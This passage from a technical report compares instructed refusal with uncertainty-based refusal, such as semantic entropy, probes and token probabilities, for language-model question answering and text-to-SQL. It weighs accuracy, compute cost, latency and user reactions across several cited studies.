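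This problem affects every score that measures how much of the model's probability goes to one answer. Taking more samples only gives a more precise measure of the same spread. Stated confidence has the same weakness if the prompt makes the model divide 100% among candidate answers, because Adler and Costa would then get 50% each. That form did well in Wang and Zhang's tests, but it is unsuitable for requests like this one.

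Scores that rate one answer at a time avoid the problem in principle. The model can give a high probability to "true" when asked whether Adler ordered in April, and also when asked about Costa. P(True), a single stated number and a probe trained on correctness could all work this way. The builder can also have the software rewrite the request as "List all customers who ordered in April", which has one right answer, but the comparison must then ignore the order of the names.

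### When the questions change

A threshold can also stop working without any change in the estimator. Suppose that a threshold lets through 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and that the questions become harder:

| Per 100 questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong if the system always answered | 80 / 20 | 40 / 60 |
| Right answers delivered | 64 | 32 |
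| Wrong answers delivered | 4 | 12 |
| Selective risk | 6% | 27% |

The score separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before, but the share of delivered answers that are wrong has more than quadrupled.

This can be checked on real questions using counts from Huang and colleagues, who used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, post-trained Mistral-7B had a selective risk of 9% on TriviaQA and 21% on PopQA. In four other post-trained models, the risk was 3% to 5% on TriviaQA and 9% to 12% on PopQA. The paper's tables give different counts of how many answers passed the threshold, so the difference between the sets is more reliable than the individual risk figures. A builder who set the threshold on trivia would get two to three times the expected error rate on questions about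 obscure subjects.

Harder questions were only part of the cause. The threshold let through 11% of Mistral-7B's wrong answers to the trivia questions but 15% of its wrong answers to the obscure questions in PopQA, so wrong answers on PopQA were also more likely to get a high score.

Probes can fail more badly, because their scores may stop ranking answers correctly. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on three other sets. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, although the same kind of probe did well when trained on the new questions. On a fourth set, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank answers backwards.

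Probes do better on new questions when they are trained on more varied ones. When the researchers trained probes on three question sets and tested them on another, the average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five post-trained models. The weakness is therefore partly due to how the probes are trained. A low score on new questions can also mean that those questions are harder. The score of Wagner's answerability probe fell from at least 0.97 on SelfAware to between 0.65 and 0.70 on CREPE, but a probe trained on CREPE itself scored only slightly higher, at 0.69 to 0.73.

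A builder can distinguish these cases by regularly grading a random sample of recent questions, including those the system refused. If the score still ranks right answers above wrong ones, a new threshold may be enough to bring the risk back down, though it will also lower coverage. If it no longer does, the builder needs a different estimator or new training questions for the probe.

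## What does each method cost?

Refusing by instruction needs far less computation than estimating uncertainty from repeated samples. The instruction adds only a sentence or two to the prompt, whereas with ten extra samples the model has to generate ten more full answers and the software has to compare them. The comparison between the two methods is less clear for waiting time, engineering work and false refusals.

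### Computation

Suppose the prompt in the shop's system has 2,000 tokens, most of them describing the table, and an answer has 100. To estimate uncertainty, the system generates ten extra answers. At invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, one question costs:

| | One answer | Ten extra answers, prompt processed each time | Ten extra answers, prompt processed once |
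|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2,000 | 22,000 | 2,000 |
| Output tokens | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Price | 0.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 1.5 cents |

The price rises elevenfold without prompt reuse but only triples with it, because most of the tokens are in the prompt, which all the samples share. Reuse can matter more than the number of samples. Five extra answers without reuse would cost 3 cents, twice as much as ten with it. A provider may charge a reduced rate for reused tokens, in which case the real price would lie between the last two columns. In 2026, *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* estimated the overhead of semantic entropy at 5 to 10 times, which would be too high for a system with a long, reused prompt and short answers.

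By comparison, a 30-token instruction to refuse would raise the price of one answer by about 1%, but it would save a little money whenever the model wrote a short refusal instead of a full answer.

Comparing the samples also takes computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking whether each answer in a pair implies the other takes 90 checks. The software can reduce this number by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. It then compares nine pairs if all ten answers have the same meaning, and all 45 if every answer has a different meaning. Kernel language entropy, a variant described in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, uses the strength of agreement between every pair instead of sorting answers into groups, so it needs all 90 checks.

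A small inference model can do these checks with little compute. With a large language model, each check might use 250 input tokens for two answers and a short instruction. Ninety checks would then use 22,500 input tokens, slightly more than all eleven answers use without prompt reuse.

Taking fewer samples reduces the compute needed to generate them roughly in proportion. But McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the usual discrete calculation of semantic entropy comes out too low when there are few samples. For example, if a model gives two meanings with equal probability, the true entropy is 0.69. Two samples have the same meaning half the time, which gives an entropy of 0, so the average estimate is only 0.35. The average rises to 0.58 with five samples and 0.64 with ten.

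If a builder sets a threshold using ten samples and then takes only five to save money, more uncertain answers will get through. Setting the threshold again with five samples fixes this, though the scores will still be noisier. McCabe and colleagues propose a correction that estimates how many meanings the model could produce, including those missing from the samples.

### Waiting time

Suppose the model takes 50 milliseconds to process the prompt and 10 milliseconds to generate each token. One answer takes about a second, and eleven answers generated one after another take about 11.5 seconds. If the hardware can generate all eleven at once, the wait is little more than a second, plus the time for the comparisons.

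Parallel sampling shortens the wait but does not reduce computation. The system still generates 1,100 tokens, and on a busy server the extra answers take up capacity needed for other users' questions. The user must also wait for the longest sample to finish, so if one of the eleven answers runs to 300 tokens, the wait is about three seconds.

Total times also don't show how long the user waits for the first words. With instructed refusal, the software can display the answer as the model writes it, so the first words appear almost immediately. A system that scores finished answers has to hold the whole answer until the score is ready, or risk withdrawing text the user has already read.

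Uncertainty estimates that do not need extra samples add much less computation. The model already computes an answer's token probabilities while generating it. P(True) needs one more forward pass (a single run of the text through the model), and with prompt reuse that pass only has to process the answer and a short question about it.

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports times for another fast method of estimating uncertainty, which slightly disturbs the model's numerical representation of the text and records how much the output probabilities change. On an 8-billion-parameter model, generating a response took 12.79 seconds on average. The estimate added 0.28 seconds (about 2%) or 0.90 seconds (about 7%), depending on the version.

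### The timings in the LatentRefusal paper

*LatentRefusal* uses a hidden-state probe to judge whether a database question is answerable before the model writes any SQL. On Qwen3-8B, the paper reports a waiting time of 54 ms for the probe and 53 ms for self-evaluation, in which the model judges whether it can answer. It lists semantic entropy at "52*10", or 520 ms.

The paper's table lists 520 ms for semantic entropy, but its text gives 740 ms and reports that the probe is 13.7 times faster. With the table's figure, the probe would be 9.6 times faster. The extra 220 ms might be the time needed to compare the samples, but the paper does not explain the difference.

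A larger problem is that the table counts forward passes, and the 52 ms pass through the prompt produces only one new token. Semantic entropy needs ten finished SQL queries, and each further token takes another pass. These later passes are faster because each processes only one new token, but there are many of them. In the perturbation experiment, 20 passes took 0.90 seconds, or 45 ms each, and generating a whole response took nearly 300 times as long as one pass. An SQL query would be much shorter than those long reasoning responses, but one pass still can't be counted as a whole query.

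If the 52 ms covers only one pass, the table understates how long semantic entropy takes. At the invented speeds above, ten 100-token queries would take more than ten seconds in sequence or about one second in parallel, compared with 54 ms for the probe. The probe's speed advantage in deciding whether to answer would then be larger than the paper claims.

When the system does answer a question, the probe saves no time, because the system has to generate a query anyway. The paper attributes 2 ms to the probe itself and argues that the remaining 52 ms add no time, since the model has to process the prompt in any case. That holds only if the probe and the answer use the same prompt. In the paper's pseudocode for an optional combined system, they use different prompts, so the whole 54 ms would be extra. Either way, the added time is small next to a second of generation.

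A screenshot from a working financial system shows about 467 ms per decision, almost nine times the 54 ms in the table. The system ran on a different graphics card, and the paper does not give the length of its prompts. An accepted question and a refused one took the same time, so the 467 ms probably does not include writing the SQL. The wait is still short, but builders should measure it on their own hardware before planning around 54 ms.

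### An overhead for three samples

Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025) give a much lower overhead for sampling in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They state that three samples typically require "1.5–2.2× baseline" for UniCR, a system that combines several uncertainty signals.

The reported overhead of 1.5 to 2.2 times is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which multiplies the time for one answer by the number of samples and then adds the time for retrieving and checking evidence. By that formula, three samples should take about three times as long as one. The figures fit if "overhead" means the time added to the baseline, which would make the total 2.5 to 3.2 times the baseline. They could also fit if the system generates the samples in parallel or reuses the prompt, but the paper does not specify this.

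The range of 1.5 to 2.2 appears in the description of the method, not among the results, and seems to be an estimate, so builders have no good reason to treat it as a measured cost of sampling. Oehri and colleagues list waiting time among the things they measure and plot it against the number of samples, but their results section gives no numerical timings and its reference to a latency table is blank. Eight of the nine authors also give placeholder e-mail addresses, which is another reason for caution.

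### Probes that imitate semantic entropy

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) introduced a way to do the sampling once, during training, instead of for every question. The builder samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy and labels the question as high or low. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from the model's internal activations. In use, the method needs only one forward pass and can give a score before the model starts to answer.

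The labels come from the model's own samples, so nobody has to grade the training answers. Training on 1,000 questions with ten samples each would take as many samples as running ordinary semantic entropy on 1,000 live questions. A busy system would soon save that many samples.

In return, the builder gives up some accuracy and needs access to the model's activations, which most commercial services don't provide. *SEReDeEP* (2025) puts the loss at about 10% of precision, but takes this figure from other papers, so it is only a rough guide. Like semantic entropy, the probe misses false answers that the model repeats in every sample. It also produces a single number, which doesn't show which meanings the samples would have had. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) tries to keep that information by training a small add-on to predict the whole spread of meanings,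 again without sampling at the time of use.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Reasoning models can generate thousands of tokens on a question that has no answer, and they often express doubt before answering anyway. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses those expressions of doubt to stop the model before it finishes.

One method uses a list of 102 expressions, such as "impossible to determine", that appear more often when a mathematics problem lacks information. While the model reasons, the software counts these expressions and divides the count by the number of tokens so far. It checks this ratio every 250 tokens and stops the model if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The builder needs only the model's reasoning on answerable questions to set the threshold, and so does not have to guess which unanswerable questions users will ask.

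The researchers tested this rule on 12 reasoning models and four sets of mathematics problems:

| Problem set | Answerable problems stopped | Unanswerable problems stopped | Tokens saved on unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 5% | 71% | 63% |
| UMWP | 6% | 49% | 41% |
| MiP | 3% | 73% | 68% |
| MMLU | 3% | 75% | 70% |

Here the uncertainty signal reduces computation. Two prompts that invited the models to decline or criticise the problem had much less effect. They left the share of refusals almost unchanged on three of the sets and raised it from under 1% to 12–15% on the fourth.

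The savings in a real system depend on how many questions are unanswerable. Suppose 10 of 100 questions are unanswerable and the rates are the same as for GSM-MC. The rule would stop about seven of the 10, but also about five of the 90 answerable questions, so roughly 40% of the stops would be mistakes. If all the questions needed equally long reasoning, the correct stops would save only about 6% of the tokens.

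The method works only if the model's reasoning text contains expressions of doubt and the software can read that text during generation. It also misses reasoning that ends before the first check at 250 tokens, which largely explains the weaker result on UMWP. It is not designed to catch a confident wrong answer to an answerable question.

Using two models with 14 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues also compared the rule based on expressions of doubt with a hidden-state probe, which takes little compute to run. The probe stopped more of the unanswerable problems, but it can also stop many answerable ones when the questions differ from those it was trained on. On the two sets that differed most, it stopped 31% to 41% of the answerable problems, compared with 3% to 6% for the rule.

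### Engineering work

Most of the effort in instructed refusal goes into finding a prompt that works. Refusal rates depend on the wording and position of the instruction, so a builder might test 20 wordings in two positions on 200 labelled questions. That takes 8,000 calls to the model, the same number as drawing ten extra samples for each of 800 live questions. The computation is modest, and most of the work is writing the questions, labelling them as answerable or not, and reading the replies.

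The software also has to recognise refusals, which takes little work if they use a fixed code. For free text, *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes three options: searching for key phrases, running an existing open-source classifier or using a language model as a judge. The team, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, tested how two of the agency's chatbots refused harmful requests. A language-model judge worked best for them, but it adds another call for every reply it checks. They also advise checking the judge against human labels, which is just as necessary when the refusals concern missing information.

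Goh and colleagues recommend repeating the tests periodically after release. Retesting is especially useful when there is a new version of the model, because a wording that worked on the old version may fail on the new one. A builder who has kept the labelled questions can easily rerun the tests, but someone still has to find a better wording if the results are poor.

Uncertainty-based refusal also requires this work, because setting the threshold takes labelled questions and a new model can shift all the scores. Probes are tied even more closely to one model because they read its internal activations. *LatentRefusal* reports that its probe trains in about ten minutes on roughly 300 labelled examples but needs retraining for each new field. Collecting the labels will usually take much longer than the training. The builder also has to run and maintain the sampling code and the model that compares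 answers, whereas an instruction needs no extra software beyond the check for refusals.

### What a refusal costs the user

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to refusals. They showed 599 adults in the United States 18 questions each, with replies prepared in advance. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals, and the remaining replies were half correct and half false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

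Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. A bare refusal scored about 1.2 for satisfaction. Adding a short reason, such as not having found enough relevant information, raised the score to 1.9 among people who saw two refusals. Among those who saw four, it rose only to 1.4, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

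Overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between the groups, so a few refusals may annoy users without putting them off it. But people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that never refused. They were also worse at telling false answers from correct ones.

These ratings are a poor guide to how often a system should refuse. The participants had not asked the questions and lost nothing by believing a false answer. An employee who puts a wrong total into a tax return might have been satisfied with it when the system gave it. Training a model on such ratings would reward it for guessing.

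Nahar and colleagues also found that participants did not consider a system's answers more accurate when it sometimes refused, and concluded that users do not automatically take refusals as a sign of care. But the refusals in the study replaced equal numbers of correct and false answers, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group, and participants were right not to trust them more. The study therefore cannot show whether users would notice if refusals made a system's answers more reliable.

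For the shop, the cost of a false refusal is easier to estimate. Suppose each one makes an employee who earns $30 an hour spend ten minutes adding up orders by hand, which costs $5. At the prices above, ten extra samples without prompt reuse add 5 cents per question, or $50 per 1,000 questions. If sampling prevents the same number of wrong answers as an instruction, it recovers that cost once it causes ten fewer false refusals per 1,000 questions than the instruction does. With prompt reuse, two fewer would be enough.

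For a free chatbot whose users can look up the answer elsewhere in a few seconds, a false refusal might cost only 10 cents. Sampling without prompt reuse would then have to prevent 500 false refusals per 1,000 questions to cover its cost, and sampling with reuse would have to prevent 100.

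## What changes when the answer is a database query?

Text-to-SQL means turning a question in ordinary language into a query that a database can run. The shop's system does this for every question, and the employee normally sees only the query's result. A refusal method therefore has to catch wrong queries that run without an error message. If it relies on agreement among samples, it also has to decide when two queries mean the same thing.

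### A wrong query that runs

Suppose an employee asks how much the average customer spent, and the model writes this query:

`SELECT AVG(amount) FROM orders`

The database returns 136.25, which is the average value of an order. The shop's three customers spent 545 in total, so the average customer spent 181.67. The query is valid SQL, so the database runs it without an error, but it answers a different question from the one the employee asked.

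*Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL* (2025) separates syntactic errors, which stop a query from running, from semantic errors, which let it run with the wrong table, column or value. Software can detect a syntactic error immediately, but repairing it automatically can make matters worse. Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) found this in *Query Carefully*, using a system for questions about cancer biomarkers. When a query failed to run, their software sent the error message back to the model and asked for a correction, up to three times. The database errors disappeared but the number of wrong results rose, so at least some failures that had produced an error message no longer did.

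A wrong sentence can contain a doubtful detail or a hedge that makes the reader suspicious, but the figure 136.25 has neither, and an employee who can't read SQL can't check it. *LatentRefusal* adds that wrong queries can corrupt reports or expose private data. Someone who reads SQL, though, can check a query more easily than a sentence recalled from a model's memory. The software could also label the result "average amount per order", which might let the employee notice the mistake.

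Questions that need a refusal are common in practice. Saxer and colleagues report that *Know What I don't Know*, by Wang, Gao and colleagues, found that 20% of users' questions to a commercial text-to-SQL product were ambiguous, unanswerable or otherwise problematic.

### Why agreement is hard to measure

Semantic entropy requires software to decide whether two sampled answers have the same meaning. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every database, as *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) defines it, and not just on the one at hand. No procedure can decide this for every possible pair of queries, a known result that *LLM-SQL-Solver* (2023) cites. Practical systems therefore compare something simpler, such as the text of the queries, the tables, columns and values they mention, or the results they return. Each of these can go wrong on the orders table:

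| Pair of queries | Same text? | Same tables, columns and values? | Same result today? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders where amount > 100; orders where 100 < amount | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of all amounts; average of all amounts | No | Yes | No | No |
| Customer with the highest total; customer with the largest single order | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Both queries in the last row return Costa today. If Adler places another order for 200, his total rises to 365 and the two queries return different names.

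How the system compares queries affects which questions it refuses. If the model writes the same query in ten different ways, comparing their text gives a semantic entropy of 2.30 instead of 0, and the system refuses a question it could have answered. Comparing only tables and columns can make the entropy too low, because it counts a sum and an average of the same column as the same answer, and the system may then answer a question it should have refused.

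A language model can also judge equivalence, but *SQLGovernor* (2025) reports that such judges are less accurate on complex queries and tend to declare queries equivalent when they are not. That bias would make the entropy too low. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites an industrial study in which language models proposed over 3,100 rewrites of working queries, and about a third returned different results from the originals. Formal checkers are more rigorous, but some can prove equivalence only for restricted kinds of query. Others search small example databases for a disagreement, and failing to find one does not prove that the queries are equivalent.

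The obvious alternative is to run the queries and compare their results. *LatentRefusal* objects that this means executing doubtful queries to decide whether they are safe to execute. The objection is decisive if the system's account can change or delete data, but much weaker if the account can only read, has a time limit and sees only what the employee may see. The main danger in the shop is that an employee believes a wrong number, and comparing ten results that the employee never sees doesn't cause that. The queries still put extra load on the database, which may be serious for a large company. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing results where high assurance is necessary and the burden of running the queries is acceptable.

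Some evidence suggests that a builder who doesn't run the queries has a usable, though somewhat worse, substitute in checking whether they agree on tables, columns and values. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) tested several kinds of agreement with four models that are now dated, on two standard sets of questions. Agreement on results always separated right queries from wrong ones best. Agreement on tables, columns and values scored one to six points lower in AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100.

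### The argument for deciding before any SQL exists

*LatentRefusal* uses these difficulties to argue for a hidden-state probe. A model trained to be helpful will write plausible SQL for a question that the database can't answer. Instructed refusal depends on the text the model generates, so it is sensitive to the wording of the prompt and can fail when the model hallucinates, though this last claim would be circular without an independent test. Sampling avoids this dependence but takes more computation, and comparing the sampled queries may require running them. The model's activations may already show that the question and the database description don't match while it is reading them. A probe can detect this mismatch, so the system can refuse before the model writes any SQL.

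The argument against sampling is sound, but it doesn't apply to all uncertainty estimates. Token probabilities come from generating a single query, which doesn't have to be run. *LatentRefusal* excludes them by requiring a decision before generation. That requirement is stricter than necessary for safety, because a query does no harm until the database runs it or someone copies it. Deciding before generation mainly saves the computation of writing a query that the system would discard.

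The probe also judges only answerability, so a wrong query for the March total would still get through.

### How the probe works

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. *LatentRefusal* gives an unmodified 8B model a prompt containing the database description and the question, then takes the numbers for all the tokens from one layer near the middle. The description usually takes up most of the prompt, while the evidence that the question can't be answered may be a single missing column. *LatentRefusal* therefore uses a probe that can look at all the tokens and learn which to ignore.

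The probe shortens each token's list from 4,096 numbers to 512 and passes it through four small layers of its own. Each layer lets the tokens exchange information, transforms them, and applies a "gate", which multiplies features by weights that depend on the input. During training, the gate can learn to reduce features from irrelevant parts of the database description. The probe then averages over the tokens and outputs a probability that the question is answerable. The system refuses if this probability falls below a threshold that the builder sets using labelled questions. The probe has 19 million parameters, less than 0.3% of the model's size.

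The researchers' tests support some parts of this design better than others. With Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, the full probe scored 87.1 on the measure explained below, compared with 85.4 without its gate and 70.4 for a simple linear classifier. With 300 test questions and one random seed, the gate's 1.7-point gain could easily be due to chance.

Using a middle layer hardly mattered either. AUROC ranged only from 0.876 to 0.887 across the five layers tested, and the earliest layer matched the middle one at 0.884. Activations that early contain little beyond the words of the prompt, so the probe may be comparing the question with the columns itself rather than detecting a result the model has already computed.

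In training, ambiguous questions get the same label as unanswerable ones, so the output doesn't tell the employee whether to reword the question or give up. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Schema Descriptions for Unanswerable Question Detection in Clinical Data*, Han, Lim and colleagues propose predicting which parts of the database a question needs, an approach they consider easier to interpret.

### What the scores compare

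*LatentRefusal* measures accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of positive decisions that are right) and recall (the share of positive cases that the system finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The paper uses four sets of questions. The first is a private Chinese set from business and finance. AMBROSIA pairs clear questions with ambiguous ones, TriageSQL contributes medical questions, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension without SQL.

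| Method | Private set | AMBROSIA | SQuAD 2.0 | TriageSQL | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 80.2 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| Probe, Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 80.9 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1 | 62.1 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 69.3 |
| Semantic entropy, Qwen3-8B | 72.7 | 58.0 | 82.4 | 66.6 | 70.0 |
| Self-evaluation, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 64.6 | 74.2 | 67.2 | 68.2 |
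| Self-evaluation, Qwen3-8B | 68.1 | 60.2 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 68.0 |
| Instruction, DeepSeek-Chat | 97.2 | 70.3 | 87.4 | 77.8 | 83.2 |

The instruction beat semantic entropy by 13 to 14 points on average, which is surprising because the paper calls instructed refusal brittle. However, the main results include the instruction only for DeepSeek-Chat, which is far larger than the two 8B models. The closest comparison on both 8B models is self-evaluation, a form of P(True), which scored one to two points below semantic entropy. Self-evaluation applies a threshold to an uncertainty score, so it is only a stand-in for an instruction. The instruction's advantage may therefore come entirely from the larger model.

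Semantic entropy was also at a disadvantage because the researchers, to avoid running queries, treated two queries as equal only if their syntax matched. They acknowledge that this may understate what the method can do. On TriageSQL, its F1 scores were 66.7 and 66.6, no better than labelling every question positive. The other figures for this set imply that about half of the test questions were positive, in which case labelling them all positive would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7.

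It did much better on SQuAD, where the answers are ordinary text, which fits the idea that comparing SQL was the problem. The evidence is weak, though, because labelling everything positive would also score 82.4 if 70% of the SQuAD questions were positive.

The table doesn't show that, for each set, the researchers trained the probe on about 300 labelled questions of the same kind as the test questions, while DeepSeek-Chat received no examples. This gave the probe an advantage, because it could learn what a particular dataset counts as ambiguous, which a general instruction doesn't specify. Two older probes that also learned from labels averaged between 82.9 and 84.6 on the 8B models, while the best method without labels reached 73.8. Most of the probe's lead over semantic entropy therefore seems to come from training on labelled questions, and only four to six points from the new design.

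Nobody outside the project can check the results on the private set. That set also looks easy for any method with labels or a large model, since the paper's example of a question to refuse is about the transparency of a bank's financial statements, which is obviously not a database query. Without this set, the probe averages about 85, DeepSeek-Chat with the instruction 78.5, and semantic entropy about 70. The order stays the same, but the gap between the instruction and semantic entropy shrinks to between eight and ten points.

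A high F1 can also hide a serious weakness. On TriageSQL, the probe with Qwen3-8B had a recall of 99.8% and a precision of 77.2%. Half the questions in the set were positive, so the probe wrongly labelled about 30% of the negative ones as positive. A builder would need to know whether these errors were unanswerable questions accepted or answerable questions refused, but the paper doesn't make this clear. It codes answerable questions as 1, which suggests the first, but it also calls the task "refusal detection", which would imply the second.

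Some of the remaining errors are among the most believable. The probe sometimes accepted a question when a column had a similar but wrong meaning, such as gross profit instead of revenue. It also had trouble with questions that require combining several tables.

### Is instructed refusal brittle here?

*LatentRefusal* gives no direct evidence for its claim that instructed refusal is sensitive to wording. Its appendix prints one prompt, in Chinese and English, which lists five features of answerable questions and nine of unanswerable ones. The researchers did not try other wordings.

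Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, come closer to a test. They took 1,800 questions from two standard text-to-SQL sets and had a language model introduce one flaw into each, such as an ambiguous term or a column that doesn't exist. Another model and then human reviewers checked most of the altered questions. The researchers gave the originals and the altered versions to 16 models, including several from late 2026, with three prompts. All three prompts allowed the model to leave the SQL field empty. The average results were:

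| Prompt | Flaws detected | SQL withheld for flawed questions (score) | SQL written for original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write SQL | 32% | 18% | 99% |
| Write SQL; the question may contain errors | 67% | 64% | 90% |
| Write SQL; the question is flawed | 93% | 94% | 52% |

The results show that the instruction has a large effect, but not whether small changes in wording matter. The third prompt makes a false claim about every original question, and no builder would use it in a working system. The first two prompts differ in that one has an instruction and the other has none.

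If the score for withheld SQL counts as a refusal rate, the instructions made models more willing to refuse but no better at telling flawed questions from original ones. Each step down the table adds about 2.1 to the log-odds of refusing a flawed question and 2.1 to 2.2 to the log-odds of refusing an original one. Such a uniform shift can still be worthwhile. Going from the first prompt to the second raised refusals of flawed questions by 46 percentage points and of original ones by only nine, because models given no warning almost never refused an original question.

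The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. With the mild warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview withheld SQL for 71% of the flawed questions (by the same score) and still wrote it for 99.5% of the originals. DeepSeek V3.2 withheld it for 91% of the flawed questions but wrote it for only 45.5% of the originals. A builder who replaced one model with the other and kept the prompt would greatly change how often the system withheld SQL.

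Detection also depended on the kind of flaw. With the same warning, the models detected 97% of questions with contradictory conditions, 76% of those with a concept that no column could represent, like satisfaction in the shop's table, and only 24% of ambiguous questions. They usually failed because they made an unsupported assumption. A model might read "person with id 5" as an actor because the database has a table of actors. Similarly, in the shop, a model would take "best" to mean highest spending without saying so.

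The second and third prompts also asked for a separate field stating whether the question was valid. For flawed questions, the models' output nearly always matched this field. They wrote no SQL for 94% of the questions they marked invalid, and wrote SQL for 99.9% of those they marked valid. The failures therefore came mostly from incorrect validity labels. However, when the models wrongly marked original questions invalid, a third of the replies still contained a query, so the software needs a rule for which field to use.

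### Rules and examples in the prompt

Saxer and colleagues tested instructed refusal with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. Their prompt described the database and gave rules for when to reply "unanswerable question". They had GPT-4o generate questions that called for this reply, then reviewed them and kept 80, ten in each of eight categories. With the rules alone, the model recognised about 37% of these 80 questions. Its accuracy on 99 answerable questions stayed at about 50% when the rules were added.

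Examples helped far more than rules. When the prompt also contained solved examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions, the model recognised close to 80% of the unanswerable ones. Answerable examples alone helped more than unanswerable examples alone, perhaps because they show the model what the database can do.

A new system would probably score below 80%. For each test question, the software picked the most similar unanswerable examples from the same 80 questions, leaving out only the test question itself. Many prompts would therefore have contained very similar questions with the correct reply. The probe in *LatentRefusal* had a similar advantage from labelled questions of the same kind. This also suggests that DeepSeek-Chat might have scored higher with some examples.

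Two categories remained difficult with every prompt. The model recognised at most three of ten questions that could refer to several columns. When it missed the ambiguity, it usually picked one column without comment. It also recognised at most half of the questions about values that don't occur in the database. A prompt that lists only tables and columns doesn't show which values exist, so the model can't know that the shop has no customer called Dietz. A probe that reads the same description would lack the same information. Running the query would help, because an empty result is a sign that the value may not exist.

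### Confidence scores for queries

Entezari Maleki and colleagues asked how well different scores identify wrong queries to answerable questions. Spider has mostly short queries, while those in BIRD are longer and more complex. These are the AUROC values for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Score | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all tokens, multiplied | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probabilities of important tokens, multiplied | 0.80 | 0.81 |
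| Probabilities of important tokens, averaged | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Agreement on results | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Agreement on tables, columns and values | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The scores for important tokens ignore spaces and optional keywords, and they add up the probabilities of interchangeable forms, such as "!=" and "<>", which both mean "not equal". This handles part of the equivalence problem within a single query, so a system can estimate uncertainty for SQL without generating extra samples or executing queries.

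The paper concludes that methods based on token probabilities consistently beat the others, but this depends on choosing the right formula. Averaging the probabilities works best on BIRD, while on Spider multiplying them works best and averaging scores below agreement on results. A builder would have to choose between the formulas using labelled questions from the system's own database.

Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, measured how many right answers are lost when a system refuses uncertain queries. For most of their models, which are now old, they scored each query by its most uncertain token. They then fitted one bell curve to the scores of right queries and another to those of wrong ones, and refused a query if its score more probably came from the wrong-query curve. Averaged over all models and question sets, this rule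 caught about 80% of the wrong queries, but 36% of its refusals withheld a right query, and only a quarter of all requests ended with a right answer. Two stricter rules caught 87% of the wrong queries but delivered right answers to only 14% of requests.

These poor results come mainly from tests in which the databases or the structure of the queries differed from the training data. The rule worked much better on EHRSQL, a set of questions about hospital records that includes unanswerable ones. With some models, only about 10% of the refusals on EHRSQL withheld a correct query. Somov and Tutubalina also found that the rule detected unanswerable questions more readily than incorrect queries for answerable ones. This seems to contradict Wagner's finding that confidence is barely useful for detecting unanswerable questions.

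The history of EHRSQL offers a likely explanation. In 2024 it was the basis of a shared task, in which teams competed to build systems for the same data. According to Saxer and colleagues, a system earned credit for producing no SQL when a question was unanswerable and lost points for wrong queries and for attempts at unanswerable questions. At least one system, ProbGate, filtered its queries by their token probabilities. But *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL* (Yang et al., 2024) showed that certain short word patterns were often enough to identify the unanswerable questions. A model trained on the answerable questions could therefore become uncertain simply because the wording was unfamiliar. An employee's question about satisfied customers would not necessarily contain unfamiliar wording.

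A separate model can also check the query. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) compares agreement among samples with a verifier that reads the question, the database description and the query. It reports that the verifier achieves a better trade-off between coverage and errors than agreement can.

Most of these studies count a query as right if it returns the same result as a human-written query on the test database, so the equivalence problem affects grading too. If the shop's test question asks for the customer with the highest total, a query for the largest single order also returns Costa and counts as right. A threshold set with such labels lets through more errors than the builder has measured. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes the same point about conformal guarantees in its subtitle, "execution labels set the reported risk". Testing each query on several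 versions of the table, including one where Adler has placed another order for 200, would expose the wrong query.

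## Which works better on the same questions, and does combining them help?

In the closest comparison available, a threshold on estimated uncertainty let through as many right answers as an instruction to refuse, and about a quarter fewer wrong ones. That test used one small open model and only questions that had answers. Training a model to decline changes the comparison, because the model may also learn to answer better. Combining an instruction with a threshold can help if each catches errors that the other misses, but the combined system can also make the false refusals of both.

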